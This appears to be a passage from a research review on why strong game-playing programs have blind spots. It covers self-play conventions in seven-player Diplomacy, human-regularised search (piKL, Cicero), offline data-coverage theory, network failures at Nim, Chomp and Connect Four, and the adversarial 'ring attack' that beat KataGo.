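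These figures don't all measure blind spots, because in a game with simultaneous moves a player can also gain by predicting which options a fixed opponent chooses too often, as in rock-paper-scissors.

### Why self-play did not fit in with seven players

In two-player Diplomacy, an equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent, but this isn't guaranteed with seven players. A strategy may then work well only if the other players share the same habits.

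Suppose that in Diplomacy, either of two allies, A and B, can attack a province while the other supports. If both expect A to attack, neither gains by changing alone, and the same is true if both expect B to attack. A program that learned in self-play to have B attack will fail whenever its partner expects A to attack, even if it knows how to carry out both arrangements.

Bakhtin and colleagues trained a seven-player version of DORA from scratch. They also trained a version that started from networks trained on human games and kept drawing its candidate orders from the human-trained network. The table shows the average score of one copy of a program against six copies of another.

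| One copy of | Against six SearchBots | Against six DORAs | Against six human-started versions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SearchBot | – | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| DORA | 11.0% | – | 2.2% |
| Human-started version | 36.3% | 3.2% | – |

One DORA agent playing against six SearchBots scored below the 14.3% average, but one SearchBot playing against six DORAs did far worse. This could mean that six DORAs cooperate well with one another, so a second training run of DORA gives better evidence. One agent from the first run or the second scored 3.2% or 7.5% against six from the other run. Both runs used the same method, so a general lack of skill is unlikely to explain both scores, and the agents had probably learned incompatible habits.

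Longer training could also hurt the human-started version, whose score against six SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000. After 100,000 updates, it scored 34.3% when the orders it considered during training were still based on human games, but 20.5% when self-play could change those too. Human games had given the program a useful starting point, but self-play moved it away from the conventions its opponents followed.

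DORA played a lot of Diplomacy in training, but almost never with players who cooperate as people do. This kind of gap differs from an overlooked winning move.

### Searching close to human play

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, introduced a method called piKL that keeps a search close to human play. It gives each order set a value, as an ordinary search does, but penalises the program for moving away from the probabilities of a human-trained network. The program tries to maximise

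$$\text{expected reward} - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where $\pi$ is the program's strategy, $\tau$ is the human-trained network's strategy, and $D_{KL}$ measures how far the first departs from the second. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Once the search has settled, the probability of an order set $a$ is roughly proportional to

$$\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}$$

where $Q(a)$ is its average reward in the search.

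Suppose people choose order set A 90% of the time and B 10%, but B has an expected score of 0.4 and A only 0.3. With $\lambda$ at 1, the program plays B about 11% of the time, close to the human rate. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, it plays B 23% of the time, and at 0.01 it plays B nearly always.

If people choose B only once in 10,000 games, the program with $\lambda$ at 0.1 plays it about 0.03% of the time despite its higher score. Even with $\lambda$ at 0.01, the program plays A almost a third of the time. Staying close to human play makes a program easier to cooperate with, but it can also lead the program to neglect good moves that people rarely play.

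Staying close to human play also helps piKL predict people's moves. Networks that only imitate people often play worse than the people they learned from, partly because people plan ahead and the networks don't. In Diplomacy without negotiation, piKL predicted human moves at least as well as pure imitation while playing much better.

*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) combines this search with self-play to train a program called Diplodocus. The search draws a different $\lambda$ for each player on each iteration, because some people follow common habits more closely than others. Diplodocus then chooses its own orders with a low $\lambda$, which lets it choose stronger orders while still modelling the other players as fairly human.

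AlphaStar used a similar penalty mainly to help it explore, while Diplodocus used its penalty mainly to predict other players and cooperate with them.

The researchers tested two versions of Diplodocus in a 200-game tournament with 62 human players, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and ranked first and third by Elo. This shows that the method worked in ordinary games with people. The result is weaker evidence about blind spots, because anonymity gave people little chance to find a weakness in one program and exploit it repeatedly.

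Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, extended this approach to Diplomacy with negotiation. It used a version of piKL to choose its orders and a language model to exchange messages with other players. In 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game. Human data was even more important here, because nothing in self-play from scratch would lead agents to communicate in English.

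### Language models in both games

More recent programs often start from a general-purpose language model. *DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned for Diplomacy that chooses orders one unit at a time to avoid considering every combination. It outperformed several programs, including Cicero, but these results came from games among programs, so they do not show how well it cooperates with people.

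In StarCraft II, a language model may know about a strategy and still fail to use it. *Hierarchical Expert Prompt for Large-Language-Model* (2025) gave a model written tactics and priorities from human experts, and the model became the first language-model player to beat the built-in elite bot in a text version of the game. Without the tactics, the model did not build carriers, a powerful late-game warship, even when it had plenty of the gas they require, and it ran short of gas when the priorities were removed. Each test covered only three games, but the results suggest that expert advice helped with a plan the model did not follow on its own.

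*SC2Arena and StarEvolve* (2025) instead trained a language model on games played by stronger language models. Selecting games with a scoring rule worked better than training on every win. This method did not need human games, but the scoring rule determined which kinds of play the model was trained on.

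## How much of a game must training cover, and when is coverage not enough?

Human games, self-play and search all leave parts of a game unexamined. Some of these gaps are harmless, since a chess player can win without knowing how every bad opening turns out. Theorists have worked out which gaps matter for a program that learns from a fixed set of games and can't play new ones. But filling the gaps is not always enough, because in small games that a computer can solve exactly, networks have misplayed positions that their training games very probably contained.

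### What a fixed set of games must contain

Consider first a player with no opponent. The concentrability coefficient measures how well a dataset covers a target strategy, usually the best one:

$$C = \max_{s,a}\frac{d_{\text{target}}(s,a)}{d_{\text{data}}(s,a)}$$

For each position $s$ and move $a$, the ratio is how often the target strategy reaches $s$ and plays $a$, divided by how often the data contains that move in that position. If the target strategy would play a certain move in 2% of its games and the data contains it in 0.01%, the ratio is 200. $C$ is the largest such ratio, and it is infinite if the target strategy would ever play a move that the data lacks in that position. The amount of data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to $C$.

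In a game with no opponent, training data is enough if it covers the best strategy. The learner can be pessimistic and assume that anything that rarely appears in the data will turn out badly. It still rates the best strategy accurately because that strategy appears often, and its pessimism prevents it from rating a poorly covered alternative higher by chance.

In two-player games where one side wins what the other loses, data covering both players' equilibrium strategies may not be enough to find those strategies. Cui and Du (2022) proved this in *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?*

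A small example shows why. A row player chooses a1 or a2, and a column player chooses b1 or b2. The table gives the row player's payoff in two games.

| Choices | In the data? | Game 1 | Game 2 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| a1, b1 | yes | 0 | 0 |
| a1, b2 | no | +1 | −1 |
| a2, b1 | no | −1 | +1 |
| a2, b2 | yes | 0 | 0 |

In Game 1, a1 is better for the row player whatever the opponent does, and b1 is better for the column player, so the equilibrium is a1 with b1. In Game 2, the equilibrium is a2 with b2. The data covers both equilibria, but the learner can't tell from the data which game produced it.

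Suppose the row player chooses a1 with probability $p$. In Game 1, an opponent who always plays b1 wins $1-p$ per round on average. In Game 2, an opponent who always plays b2 wins $p$. These two losses add up to 1, so the row player loses at least 0.5 per round in at least one of the games, whereas equilibrium play would have lost nothing. More observations of the same two combinations would not help.

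The training data must cover each player's equilibrium strategy against everything the other player could do. Cui and Du call this condition unilateral concentration. They proved that it is enough, and that no weaker condition is enough for every game. The data does not have to include cases where both players leave the equilibrium. In a game with one decision and 100 options for each player, where each player's equilibrium strategy is a single option, the data must cover 199 of the 10,000 combinations.

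### Why records of good play fall short

Cui and Du's proof uses data that omit only one combination of moves, and they note that it also works when the players take turns. Suppose that in a chess game White can play a quiet move or a sacrifice, and Black has two replies to each. The records show that the quiet move is worth 0.25 to White after Black's best reply. They show only one reply to the sacrifice, after which White's position is worth 0.75. White's best move depends on the missing reply, so more records of the same kind can't settle the choice. White should play the quiet move if that reply refutes the sacrifice and leaves White with 0, but should sacrifice if it is a mistake that leaves White with 1.

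Strong players' games tend to lack examples of bad moves and the correct replies to them. Whittington blamed this gap for his chess network's failure to capture carelessly placed queens. To meet Cui and Du's condition, a collection would need games in which a perfect player faces every kind of bad or strange play. Adding games between strong and weak players, as H. G. Muller suggested, would supply some of these. Self-play produces them only while the program still makes the mistakes.

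The condition is also very hard to meet in a long game. If an opponent had 200 choices on each of 100 turns, a perfect player could face about 10<sup>230</sup> different sequences of play. Nobody can check whether a collection of Go games meets the condition, because nobody knows the equilibrium strategies.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games*, calculated how much data a learner needs when the condition holds. Apart from a logarithmic factor, the number of samples is at most about

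$$\frac{C\,S\,(A+B)}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $S$ is the number of positions, $A$ and $B$ are the numbers of moves available to the two players, $1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the length of the game, and $\varepsilon$ is the error allowed. Halving the error takes four times as much data. Cui and Du's earlier bound had $A \times B$ where this one has $A+B$, so with 100 moves each, the new bound replaces a factor of 10,000 with 200.

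The $C$ in this formula is a version of the coefficient that covers one-sided departures from the equilibrium. Yan and colleagues cap the numerator of each ratio, so a very common situation doesn't have to be equally common in the data. Once the learner has enough examples of it, further ones add little.

These calculations treat every position as separate, so data on one position gives no information about another. Go has about 10<sup>170</sup> legal positions, so the formula can't serve as a practical target. Zhong, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration*, allowed some generalisation by describing each combination of position and moves with a list of known features, and assuming that rewards and next positions depend linearly on those features. Their learner is uncertain about a combination only if its features are unlike those in the data, whether or not that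 exact combination occurred. They too found that covering the equilibrium pair is not enough. The data must also cover the features of one-sided departures from it, but not every individual position. This is closer to covering kinds of position, although a Go network has to learn its own features and may learn the wrong ones.

Go and chess programs also have an advantage over these theoretical learners because they know the rules. During search, a program can try a reply that is missing from its training data and examine the positions that follow. The gap in the data matters when the search skips that reply or misjudges the result.

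### Nim and the nim-sum

Nim is a useful test of whether a network can learn what its data contains, because a short calculation gives the right move in every position. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

To find out who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary and look at each column of digits. If a column has an odd number of ones, write 1 below it, and otherwise write 0. The result is called the nim-sum. For heaps of 3, 4 and 5, the calculation is:

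| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the nim-sum is zero, the player to move loses against correct play. Otherwise, the player can win by making it zero. Here, taking two counters from the heap of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, and every binary column then has an even number of ones. Any move by the opponent changes at least one binary digit of one heap, so the nim-sum is no longer zero, and the first player can make it zero again.

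Each column is a parity problem: is the number of ones odd or even? Parity is hard for networks because knowing only some of the digits doesn't help. Suppose there are ten heaps, each holding one counter or none, and the player to move wins if the number of counters is odd. If one heap is covered up, a player can't tell from the other nine who is winning. But a Go player who sees nine tenths of the board can usually make a decent guess. A network learns through many small changes that each reduce its error, and a rule that uses only some of the heaps does little to reduce it.

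### Training a program on Nim

In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) trained AlphaZero-style programs on Nim, an impartial game, meaning that both players have the same moves available. They started with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, then added heaps of 11 and 13. Their network read the counters as a string of digits. The policy and value networks shared a layer designed for sequences, and the program ran 50 to 100 search passes per move.

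All the programs became stronger against their earlier versions, although the seven-heap program stopped improving after about 420 rounds of training. With five heaps, the policy network's top-ranked move was correct far more often than a random move, but with seven heaps it was correct barely more often. The table shows how often the value network correctly identified whether the player to move was winning. The last column, calculated from the nim-sum, shows the score of a network that labels every position a win.

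| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network correct | Always answering "win" |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

Zhou and Riis compare these results with a coin toss, which is too low a baseline for the five-heap network. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move, so always predicting a win would be right 90% of the time. The network's 90% accuracy therefore doesn't show that it had learned the nim-sum. With six and seven heaps, they tested a random sample of 10,000 positions. If they sampled evenly from all possible positions, both networks did worse than always predicting a win. A likely reason is that won and lost positions alternate in well-played games, so the training data contains similar numbers of each.

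A lack of data could also partly explain the seven-heap failure. From the description, training appears to have run for about 500 rounds of 100 games, each around 16 moves long. That would produce about 800,000 examples, little more than one for each possible position, and self-play doesn't spread them evenly. Five heaps make a better test because a similar run would average over 100 examples per position.

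In one of two controlled experiments with five heaps, Zhou and Riis replaced the networks with tables that stored move probabilities and a value separately for each position. A table can't generalise, so it learns about a position only when it comes up in a game. The tables reached about 80% accuracy and chose the right move about twice as often as the policy network. This is good evidence that self-play and search can supply enough information on this board, and that the network failed to use it.

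The table and the network learned from different data, however, because each generated its own games. Training the network on the table's games would make the comparison fairer. Zhou and Riis did not do this, nor did they train the network on answers calculated from the nim-sum. They cite their own earlier finding that a modest share of wrong labels can reduce a network to random guessing about the parity of moderately long strings. Early self-play produces many wrong labels because players often lose from winning positions.

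In the other experiment, one player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. Parity no longer matters, and each player should take one counter at a time to make their supply last. The same kind of network learned this within ten rounds of training, so the way it read the board was not the problem. But "take one" is a much simpler rule than the nim-sum in every respect, so the experiment doesn't show that parity specifically made ordinary Nim hard.

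Zhou and Riis acknowledge they have not proved that AlphaZero's method can't master Nim. For example, a network that ignores the order of the heaps might do better, because the order doesn't affect the correct move.

### Champions and experts

The five-heap program played the start of the game almost perfectly. The winning first move is to take the whole heap of 9, and the policy network gave it a prior of 97.9%. But if the first player instead takes two counters from the heap of 7, the second player can win only by taking seven from the heap of 9. In that position, the network gave a prior of 97.4% to taking eight, which loses.

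Search did not correct the mistake. Based on the percentages that Zhou and Riis report, the search gave the winning move one of its first 65,536 visits and about nine of its first 4.2 million. The value network had correctly judged that taking eight would lose, so the search must have rated the winning move as badly as the losing ones. This position is only one move from the start, but a program that nearly always begins by taking the heap of 9 will rarely practise it. It is a small example of the gap that Cui and Du describe, where one player makes a mistake and the other has to punish it.

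Longer search did help in one six-heap position. The winning move had only 0.29% of the visits after 1,024 passes, but 53.7% after 65,536 and 99.1% after 4.2 million. The policy network's highest prior, which was on a wrong move, was lower there, at 47.4%. At the start of the seven-heap game, the priors were nearly equal and the value network rated every move as about even. After more than four million passes, the winning moves in the two largest heaps had 1.15% and 0.65% of the visits, below the roughly 2% that each of the 49 legal moves would get in an equal split.

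Zhou and Riis describe this uneven skill by distinguishing champions from experts. A champion gets the best possible result from the normal starting position against any opponent, often by steering the game into familiar positions. An expert plays correctly in every position that can legally arise.

Nim with one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one shows the difference between a champion, which only has to win from the starting position, and an expert, which has to play well from any position. The first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of two. Every later move takes a single counter, so no further skill is needed and a champion has to learn just one move. An expert must also handle positions where the heap of two is still there and any number of the others are gone, so it has to know whether the number of single-counter heaps left is odd or even.

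This distinction partly explains how a program can be strong and still have blind spots. KataGo does not meet the strict definition of a champion either, since adversaries beat it from the normal starting position. In self-play, it has steered games into familiar positions, but an opponent can steer them into unfamiliar ones. Zhou and Riis judged whether their own programs were champions by their Elo ratings against earlier versions, which is a much weaker test than playing against all possible opponents.

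### Is Nim too unlike chess and Go?

In chess and Go, features such as extra pieces or secure territory usually indicate who is ahead, though they don't guarantee the result. Failure at Nim therefore doesn't imply failure at those games, and AlphaZero's record shows that it learned them extremely well. Nim is more comparable to the few chess and Go positions where a tiny change reverses the result.

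Zhou and Riis looked for such positions using Leela Chess Zero, and tested an artificial pawn endgame that copies a simple version of Nim. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a prior of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%. But the value network rated the winning move at 90.3%, and the program found it after searching only a few positions. In another position, the policy network gave a higher prior to a knight move than to a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in two. The search switched to the sacrifice after 11 positions and found the mate after 15.

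Leela did much worse in a position from a game against Stockfish. White could force checkmate in five moves, starting with a quiet rook move, but Leela had not found the mate after a million positions. The policy network had given the rook move a prior of 16.5%, its second highest, so the search would have tried it almost immediately. The difficulty probably came later in the line, from moves with low priors, wrong value estimates or averages that were slow to correct. Zhou and Riis instead call this a blind spot of the policy network. Nothing about the position shows that parity was involved.

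These examples show that a strong chess program can misjudge positions that depend on exact calculation, but they don't show how often this happens or why. Search easily corrected the misjudgment in the one example built around parity.

Ladders in Go are a closer match to Nim, because a single distant stone can decide whether a ladder works. Unlike in parity, though, a second stone in the ladder's path doesn't usually change the result back. Each stone in the path is evidence that the ladder will fail, so a network can learn useful partial rules. Ladders may be hard for networks for some of the same reasons Nim is, but they should be easier to learn.

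### Connect Four and Chomp

Connect Four helps to test whether the problem is confined to impartial games. Players drop discs into a six-by-seven grid, and the first to line up four wins. Near the end, parity can matter because the number of squares left determines who has to play where, but players can also recognise threats and other useful patterns. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* compares Connect Four with Chomp, an impartial game in which each player in turn picks a square and removes it along with everything below it and to its right. The player who takes the top-left square loses.

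The researchers trained standard AlphaZero-style programs and programs that also learned from solver labels. They trained each type three times and ran 60 full self-play games per type. In these games, and in a few dozen positions reached by random moves, they checked whether the programs chose one of the solver's best moves. In Chomp, they counted only positions where the player to move could win, because every move loses in the others.

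| Game and training | Match in full games | Match from random positions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Connect Four, standard | 78.5% | 58.9% |
| Connect Four, solver labels | 84.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp 9×10, standard | 60.9% | 50.0% |
| Chomp 9×10, solver labels | 94.8% | 100% |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 47.4% | 40.0% |
| Chomp 10×11, solver labels | 100% | 82.9% |

None of the standard programs played a perfect game. In Connect Four, the first mistake came on average within the first two moves, in positions that self-play must have visited constantly. In one game, a program opened away from the centre column, although the centre is the only winning first move. It made this mistake on the empty board, so a complete lack of examples can't explain it.

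The lower scores from random positions suggest that unfamiliarity also matters, but the comparison is rough because full games include late positions where most of the board is gone or many moves are equally good. With only 34 to 56 random positions per program, most of the percentages are also uncertain by more than ten points.

The standard programs did well on square Chomp boards. In the published 9×9 and 10×10 games, the first player chose the solver's move every time. On a square board, the winning first move takes the square diagonally next to the losing corner, which leaves two arms of equal length, one row and one column. The first player then copies each of the opponent's moves on the other arm. On a 9×9 board, only 81 arrangements of the arms are possible after that first move, so the program had a simple rule to learn and very few positions to learn it in. Its perfect play from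 the starting position is therefore little evidence that it could play well from other positions.

### When the labels are the problem

The programs with solver labels used the same self-play method, search and network design. After each round of Connect Four, for example, the solver marked the best moves in the positions the program had reached in its own games. Training then added a penalty for giving those moves low probabilities. The search itself never used the solver.

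With this change, the Chomp programs went from no perfect games to 60 out of 60 on the 10×11 board, and they played 34 out of 60 perfectly on the 9×10 board. The network could evidently learn much better moves without an added collection of unusual positions, so the original training targets were a more likely obstacle. But better moves lead to different games, so the programs' coverage probably changed too, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

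Coverage still seems to have mattered on the 10×11 board. The programs matched the solver on every move in full games against themselves, but in only 29 of 35 random positions. In Connect Four, better labels delayed the first mistake from about the first or second move to the sixth, but the programs still played no perfect games. The researchers suggest that the right move in Connect Four depends more often on small differences many moves later.

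Ordinary training may mislead the value network, because when a player wins from a lost position after the opponent makes a mistake, self-play records that position as a win. In evaluation games played by finished programs with standard training, the player to move went on to win from 3.1% of lost positions on the 9×10 Chomp board, 4.3% on the 10×11 board and 14.4% in Connect Four. The same thing must also happen in training, probably more often in the early rounds when both sides play badly, but these figures don't measure how many training positions were mislabelled.

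Solver labels did not reliably reduce these cases. The rate rose to 14.0% on the 9×10 board and 17.4% in Connect Four, and fell to zero only on the 10×11 board. The programs with better labels chose better moves on all three boards. Wrong results may therefore contribute to the problem, but can't fully explain it. The other training target, the distribution of search visits, can also be wrong when the networks guiding the search are wrong.

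### Showing the network earlier positions

Søren Riis, one of the researchers behind the Nim experiments, proposed giving the network the previous position along with the current one. In Nim, this can turn a calculation over the whole board into one about a single heap. Suppose the nim-sum was zero and the opponent then reduced a heap from 5 to 3. In binary, the heap changed from 101 to 011. The first two digits changed, so the nim-sum is now 110, or 6. The player can work this out without looking at any other heap, and then needs to find a heap where flipping the same two digits gives a smaller number.

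The shortcut works only if the previous nim-sum is known. It was zero if the program has made the right move every turn, but it is unknown when the program starts from an arbitrary position, and one previous position doesn't provide it by itself. The method therefore seems better suited to making champions than experts.

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* tested a version of this idea by giving the Chomp network the three most recent positions. In full games, the programs' agreement with the solver fell from 60.9% to 48.3% on the 9×10 board and barely changed on the 10×11 board, at 46.3%. They also did worse from random positions. This doesn't refute the proposal for Nim, because a move in Nim changes only one heap. A move in Chomp can remove squares from many rows at once, and no simple way is known to update the result from that change.

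Giving a network more past positions is also unlikely to fix its blind spots in Go. AlphaZero's networks for Go, chess and shogi already received several recent positions, partly because the repetition rules depend on them. Lan and colleagues' tests showed that recent moves can also mislead a Go network.

### Telling a data gap from a learning failure

The experiments suggest a way to diagnose a known blind spot, such as a kind of capturing race that a Go program keeps misjudging.

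1. Turn off the search and test the policy and value networks separately on examples with known answers. If both are right, look for the fault in the search.
2. Count how often the training data contains such races, including games where a player makes the usual mistake and the opponent punishes it. Check a sample of the recorded winners and move targets against a solver or a much deeper search.
3. If the examples are there but the labels are wrong, correct the labels without adding any positions, and train again.
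4. If there are few examples, add many with correct labels, but keep some variants out of training. These might be races of a different length or in a different part of the board. Train a second copy on the same number of extra ordinary positions, to check that any improvement doesn't come from more training alone.
5. Test the networks on both the added and the withheld variants, again without search.

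If the network handles both the added and the withheld variants well and the second copy handles neither, the problem was missing data. If the network fails even on the examples it trained on, more of the same data is unlikely to help, and the network's design or the training method needs to change. The result is harder to interpret if the network learns the added variants but fails on the withheld ones. It may have memorised the examples, or it may have needed more variety to find the general rule. Adding ten times as many variants can help show which explanation is right. If errors on the withheld variants keep falling, more data is still helping. If they stay the same, training a network of a different design on the same positions would show whether the design is the obstacle.

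The studies of Nim and Chomp each did part of this procedure. The Nim tables showed that self-play could supply enough information, but nobody gave the same information to the network. The Chomp experiment corrected the labels, and its random positions were a rough test of variants outside the program's usual games. A gap in the data does not always produce a blind spot, since Mészáros and colleagues' chess network did well on the kinds of puzzles they had removed from its training.

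The second and third steps are harder in Go because no solver can label full-board positions. A deeper search by the same program may repeat its error, so correct labels have to come from a different program, from people, or from playing the position out until the stones are captured.

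## How did weak opponents beat the strongest Go programs, and have the repairs held?

KataGo's trouble with ring-shaped groups is unusually easy to study, even without a solver, because a capture is unambiguous. Researchers exposed it by training a weak program to beat KataGo, and people then learned to win the same way themselves. KataGo's developer added ring positions to its training in December 2022, but later attackers still won, mostly with slightly different rings.

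### Training against a frozen opponent

In self-play, a program learns from both sides of every game. The adversary in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* instead played against a copy of KataGo whose weights stayed fixed. It learned only from its own turns, because the aim was to beat KataGo, not to copy it. It started with random weights, and its network had 6 blocks of layers, compared with KataGo's 40.

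When an ordinary Go program looks ahead, it uses its own network to predict the opponent's replies. The adversary instead sampled the replies from the move probabilities given by KataGo's network, so it could plan around moves that KataGo was likely to make, including bad ones. These predictions don't include the effect of KataGo's search, so they become less accurate as KataGo searches more.

To use this method, the attacker must be able to run KataGo's network on any position they choose, but doesn't need to read its weights. During games, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

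An adversary with random starting weights would lose almost every game against the strongest KataGo, so the researchers made the task harder in stages. They first trained the adversary against early versions of KataGo, moving to a later version whenever it won more than half its games. Once it could beat the strongest version playing without search, they gradually increased that version's search to 131,072 visits per move.

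### The passing trick

The first adversary learned to make KataGo end the game too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass. Human players would then agree which stones are doomed and remove them, but the computer rules used in these matches mostly leave such stones on the board, where they stop the opponent from scoring the territory around them.

The adversary secured one corner and scattered stones across the rest of the board, where KataGo could easily have captured them. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and KataGo lost. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo predicted after its final move that it would win by about 135 points, but it lost by an average of 86.

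This adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. Training it took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

However, the result depends on the scoring rules. Lan and colleagues objected that KataGo would have won under the usual human way of scoring. But KataGo had trained under the computer rules, and the researchers who trained the adversary had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, so it did blunder under its own rules. A little search prevented this. The adversary's win rate fell to 15% when KataGo used 8 visits, and at 32 visits the adversary could no longer exploit it. The adversary also lost all 1,000 games against a version of KataGo with a hand-written rule that stopped it from passing while it still had moves to make outside its own secure territory.

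The rule made KataGo lose stones in positions where neither player wants to move first. Passing is correct there, but KataGo now had to play.

The passing trick still gives some evidence about coverage. An older KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that played random legal moves. The rule against passing prevented those losses, so KataGo had probably passed too early in them as well. Competent players don't produce such games, so KataGo's later self-play would contain very few. The adversary's own value network, which had trained on games like these, predicted that the adversary would win 98.6% of the time, and it won 98.8%. So even a small network can learn to judge these positions if it trains on them.

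### The ring attack, move by move

The researchers kept the rule against passing and repeated the training. The new adversary found the ring attack. In one typical game it played White against KataGo, which used 1,600 visits per move.

White's opening was poor, and before move 10 KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20, White began building a small group in one quarter of the board. A strong player would normally consider this group dead because it had no room for two eyes. Elsewhere, White played near the edges and left the centre to KataGo.

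From move 74, White used the supposedly dead stones to help surround KataGo's. Over the next hundred moves or so, KataGo's stones formed a ring around the small white group while other white stones slowly closed in from outside. KataGo could still have saved the ring until White played move 189, and the saving moves were easy enough that someone who had played Go for only a few months might have found one. The game went on for another 109 moves, but KataGo could not recover.

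A human can usually defend against a ring attack by capturing the weak stones inside the ring before the opponent captures the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before the ring was captured.

The adversary also made mistakes. In each of ten games that it lost, it had built a ring or something very close to one. In four of them, it missed a chance to capture the ring, and KataGo saved it. In the other six, KataGo broke through the stones around the ring, but it might have played those moves anyway to finish off a won game.

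Giving KataGo more search reduced the adversary's win rate only slowly. Without the rule against passing, KataGo lost 97% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each and are uncertain by more than ten percentage points, so the difference between them may be due to chance. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

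Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, which the researchers estimated at 14% of KataGo's training compute. A version with about half that training already won 94% of its games at 4,096 visits. The full training took about one million games, compared with 57 million for KataGo.

### Beaten by beginners, copied by an expert

A novice on the research team beat the ring adversary as both Black and White. The team then ran the adversary on the online server KGS for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It modelled every opponent as KataGo, which probably hurt its play against humans. But a better model of human players would likely have made little difference, because attacks trained on one version of KataGo often did poorly even against another.

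The adversary occasionally beat other programs without further training. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. Both programs used enough search to play at a superhuman level. These win rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs.

Pelrine did far better after studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won 14 of 15 games on KGS against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest bot available there. He beat it even after giving it three, five and nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with a nine-stone advantage would almost certainly beat anyone. Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.

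His method had the same stages as the adversary's. In the game against KataGo, he had his inner group in place by move 36 and had surrounded KataGo's ring by move 122. KataGo resigned at move 210. In a game against JBXKata005, the ring could no longer be saved by move 189 but still had several liberties, and he captured it nearly 40 moves later.

Other people have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played KataGo and analysed games with it since it became public in 2019, but the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. People need some skill at Go to use the attack, but finding it apparently took an opponent trained for the purpose.

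### Why does KataGo misjudge a ring?

Wu, KataGo's developer, told the researchers that such groups are very uncommon in normal play, so missing training data is an obvious explanation. Nobody seems to have published a count of rings in KataGo's self-play games from before the attack. The best evidence is indirect. After Wu added a small number of ring positions to the training, the original adversary soon stopped winning.

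Wu also suggested why the network might misjudge rings in particular. Information about a group spreads through the network from stone to stone. In a ring, it eventually returns to where it started, and the network may not detect the repetition. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the group as very safe. KataGo receives liberty counts from ordinary code, but these don't show whether a surrounded group will survive the next ten moves.

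*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2025) reports a related suggestion from Wu that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is alive, and that this method fails on larger groups. A local method could, for example, misjudge an eye. An eye is false if the opponent can capture some of the stones around it and force the player to fill it in. In a ring, those stones may be connected through the rest of the ring, so an eye that looks false from the nearby stones alone can be real.

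The researchers behind the original attack tested whether the ring itself matters by opening the ring in existing positions, changing as little as one stone. In a position from a real game, this changed the score by at most one point and did not affect any group's safety or the best next moves. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

The researchers also compared activity inside the network and found that two of the 256 channels in one late layer differed across the whole board depending on whether the ring was closed. When the ring was already broken and they changed a different stone, those channels showed nothing unusual. Training on ring positions had changed the same channels.

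This is good evidence that the network reacts to the closed ring and not just to a strange-looking board. It does not show that the network counts liberties twice, and the researchers note that the error may begin in an earlier layer.

The weakness may also extend beyond rings. Partway through its training, the adversary mostly attacked large groups that were not rings. It surrounded them with single stones that KataGo could have captured, and KataGo, playing without search, failed to react as its group was running out of liberties. This attack worked poorly when KataGo used search, and the adversary later switched mainly to attacking rings.

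A third explanation is that the capture lies too far ahead for the search to find. In each of ten games that KataGo lost, an expert identified the last position from which it could still have won. With the original 1,600 search visits, KataGo chose a losing move in all ten positions, but with 500,000 it chose a winning move in eight.

The adversary partly adapted to deeper search. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save itself in games with less search, and 8.4 moves after it in games at ten million visits. Distance alone probably doesn't explain the losses, since Go players routinely read ladders of thirty moves. When the researchers gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions it had lost at one million, it still chose a losing move every time. The value network's wrong estimates probably keep the search away from the line that leads to the capture,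 and a greater distance makes that error harder to correct.

### Searching for bad positions

Lan and colleagues searched directly for positions that the programs handled badly, without training an opponent. They altered positions by adding one or two almost meaningless stones, which gives about 600,000 positions to consider in an average game. To avoid checking them all, they worked backwards from the end of the game. A stone that would gain something late in the game would usually also have gained something earlier, so they could rule out that spot on the board for all earlier positions. Together with a quick test that removed most of the other candidates, this usually made the search more than 100 times faster than trying everything.

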